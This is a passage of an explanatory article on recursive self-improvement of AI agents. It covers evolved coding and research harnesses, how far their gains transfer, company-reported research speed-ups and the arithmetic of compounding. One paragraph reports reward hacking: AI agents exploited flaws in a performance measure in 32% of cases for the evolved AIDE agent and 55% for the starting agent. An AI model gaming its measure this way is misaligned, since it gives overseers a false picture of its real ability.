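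RSI-Env also compared improvers by replacing the small model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra in some runs. Both are far stronger at ordinary tasks, but neither was consistently better at this one. In all four runs without a named benchmark, Sol's changes lowered the GPQA score by 4.6 to 10.7 points. Sol also stopped after little more than an hour of the 30 available, while the small model used at least 24. The disappointing results may therefore reflect how the strong models used their time more than how well they could have done.

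### Gains that carried over to other tasks

Losses on other benchmarks are not inevitable. Here are the experiments that tested agents outside the benchmark that guided their development.

| Evolved agents | Result on the original benchmark | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% to 30.7% | 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench Verified |
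| Huxley-Gödel Machine, evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% to 61.4% | 34.8% to 40.1% on unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks |
| 16 agents in *Beneath the Surface* | 11 more reliable | 7 more reliable on a second benchmark |
| AIDE research agent | Grade of 0.703 to 0.778 | Better on all four outside benchmarks |

The first two rows show how uneven transfer can be. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, but the Polyglot agent did much worse on SWE-bench than the SWE-bench agent. A better file editor helps with nearly any programming task, while some of what the Polyglot agent learned was probably useful only for short exercises.

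A harness can also help a model other than the one it was evolved with, though how much it helps evidently depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness evolved with an older Claude model, its score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

Wang and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent as matching the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. On the 207 unseen tasks, it scored 40.1%, while the leading human-designed harness scored 39.6% with the same model. That is a difference of one task, which supports the claim that the two are about equally good. The agent solved 11 more tasks than its own starting agent.

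The best evidence of transfer comes from the AIDE study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. AIDE, a research agent from Weco AI, improves a program by repeatedly editing it and measuring the result. The researchers used one such agent to rewrite another. Each rewritten agent had a fixed budget for three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles and designing harnesses. The researchers graded each agent using private test data that it couldn't see while working.

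In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. That count is weak evidence on its own, since the system would accept about four of 99 useless proposals by luck, and two repeat runs accepted only two and four. The results on four outside benchmarks are much more convincing. The final agent beat the one it started from on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

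Three of those benchmarks resembled the selection tasks, but in the fourth the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. In all three attempts, the evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods, whereas the starting agent and the human-designed agent each found something comparable at most once. This is only one task, but tuning to puzzles and harnesses seems unlikely to have produced that result by accident.

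The rewrites look like general good practice. The evolved agent pursues several approaches at a time and gives the model short summaries, whereas the starting agent gave it the full history. On some benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter, so the same money bought more attempts. The evolved agent also cheated less on a separate set of tasks about speeding up calculations on graphics chips, exploiting flaws in the measure in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent.

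Not every rewrite did something useful. One added a rule against choosing solutions that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it had not changed any choices. Another fixed a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The fix was needed, but it may have raised the agent's grade on the selection tasks without making the agent a better researcher.

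AIDE's gains may have transferred so well because the selection tasks were broad, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The human-designed agent wrote all the rewrites in the eight-day run, so the agent making the improvements never changed. An inconclusive test gave an evolved agent that role, and the evolved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed agent. AIDE therefore got better at research on several kinds of task, but there is no sign yet that it got better at improving AIDE.

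### From one fast step to the whole research process

AI companies also have evidence from observing their own research, though nearly all of it is self-reported. Anthropic reports a 52-fold speed-up on one task involving training code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it also said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. Anthropic has not reported that AI has caused a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

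These figures are compatible, because a research project consists of many steps. If a step takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a 52-fold speed-up applies to the 10 days that its training code takes to run.

| Step | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
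| Running the training code | 10 | 0.2 |
| Other programming | 30 | 30 |
| Other experiments | 35 | 35 |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | 25 | 25 |
| Whole project | 100 | 90.2 |

The project is 1.11 times as fast. Making the code a million times as fast would barely change that, because the other 90 days remain. A 52-fold speedup would double the speed of the whole project only if it applied to about 51% of the project's original time.

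The same calculation applies to the 26% if we assume it is a share of working time. If the work Claude leads took no time, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If checking that work took people a quarter of the time the work used to take, research would be 1.24 times as fast. So even a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't imply that research speed doubled.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they instead run many more of the experiments that now need fewer resources, they may find things they would otherwise have missed, and the true benefit could be larger than the formula's estimate. It could also be smaller if the 52-fold gain came from an unpolished test program and a company's real training code has already had years of tuning.

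OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success on such a task is therefore often the joint result of people and the system. The intervention rate alone doesn't show how much time the system saves, because an intervention might take two minutes or half a day.

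Outside researchers have tested agents on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the slow part of research may be the part that coding benchmarks leave out.

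Some narrower steps are slow too. Experts still write many of the tasks that companies use to train models, each of which comes with a working environment and a program to check the answer. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on this job. An agent was given an existing task and records of a particular model attempting it, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that would exercise the same weaknesses.

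The score multiplies three parts, so a serious failure in any of them makes the whole score zero. The task must be sound and not a disguised copy, it must bring out the intended behaviour, and the model must solve it one to four times in six attempts. A task the model always or never solves teaches it little. The best agent averaged 0.18 out of 1. Difficulty was the main obstacle, because only 15% to 25% of the new tasks fell in the right range.

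The best agent did substantially better when given four times as long, but the cost of each usable task hardly changed. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can write acceptable training tasks but not efficiently. For a company, this step therefore depends on money as much as on the agents' ability. The agents' ranking also changed completely between types of work. One agent came first on command-line tasks and scored zero on business tasks, so a company couldn't use a single overall score to choose an agent for writing training tasks.

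Any speed-up could still compound, because faster research produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. If AI makes research 11% faster, and each percentage point of extra speed leads to AI that adds another 0.3 points, the total speed-up is 11 + 3.3 + 0.99 and so on, or about 16%. If each point added at least one more point, the total would grow without limit. Whether self-improvement continues without limit therefore depends far more on that ratio than on the size of the first gain.

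Nobody has measured the ratio for a whole company. A measurement would have to include the rising difficulty of finding new improvements, which lowers the ratio. Benchmarks could help estimate parts of it, but Epoch AI points out that testing AI research at realistic scales takes so much computing power that it is expensive in some cases and impractical in others.
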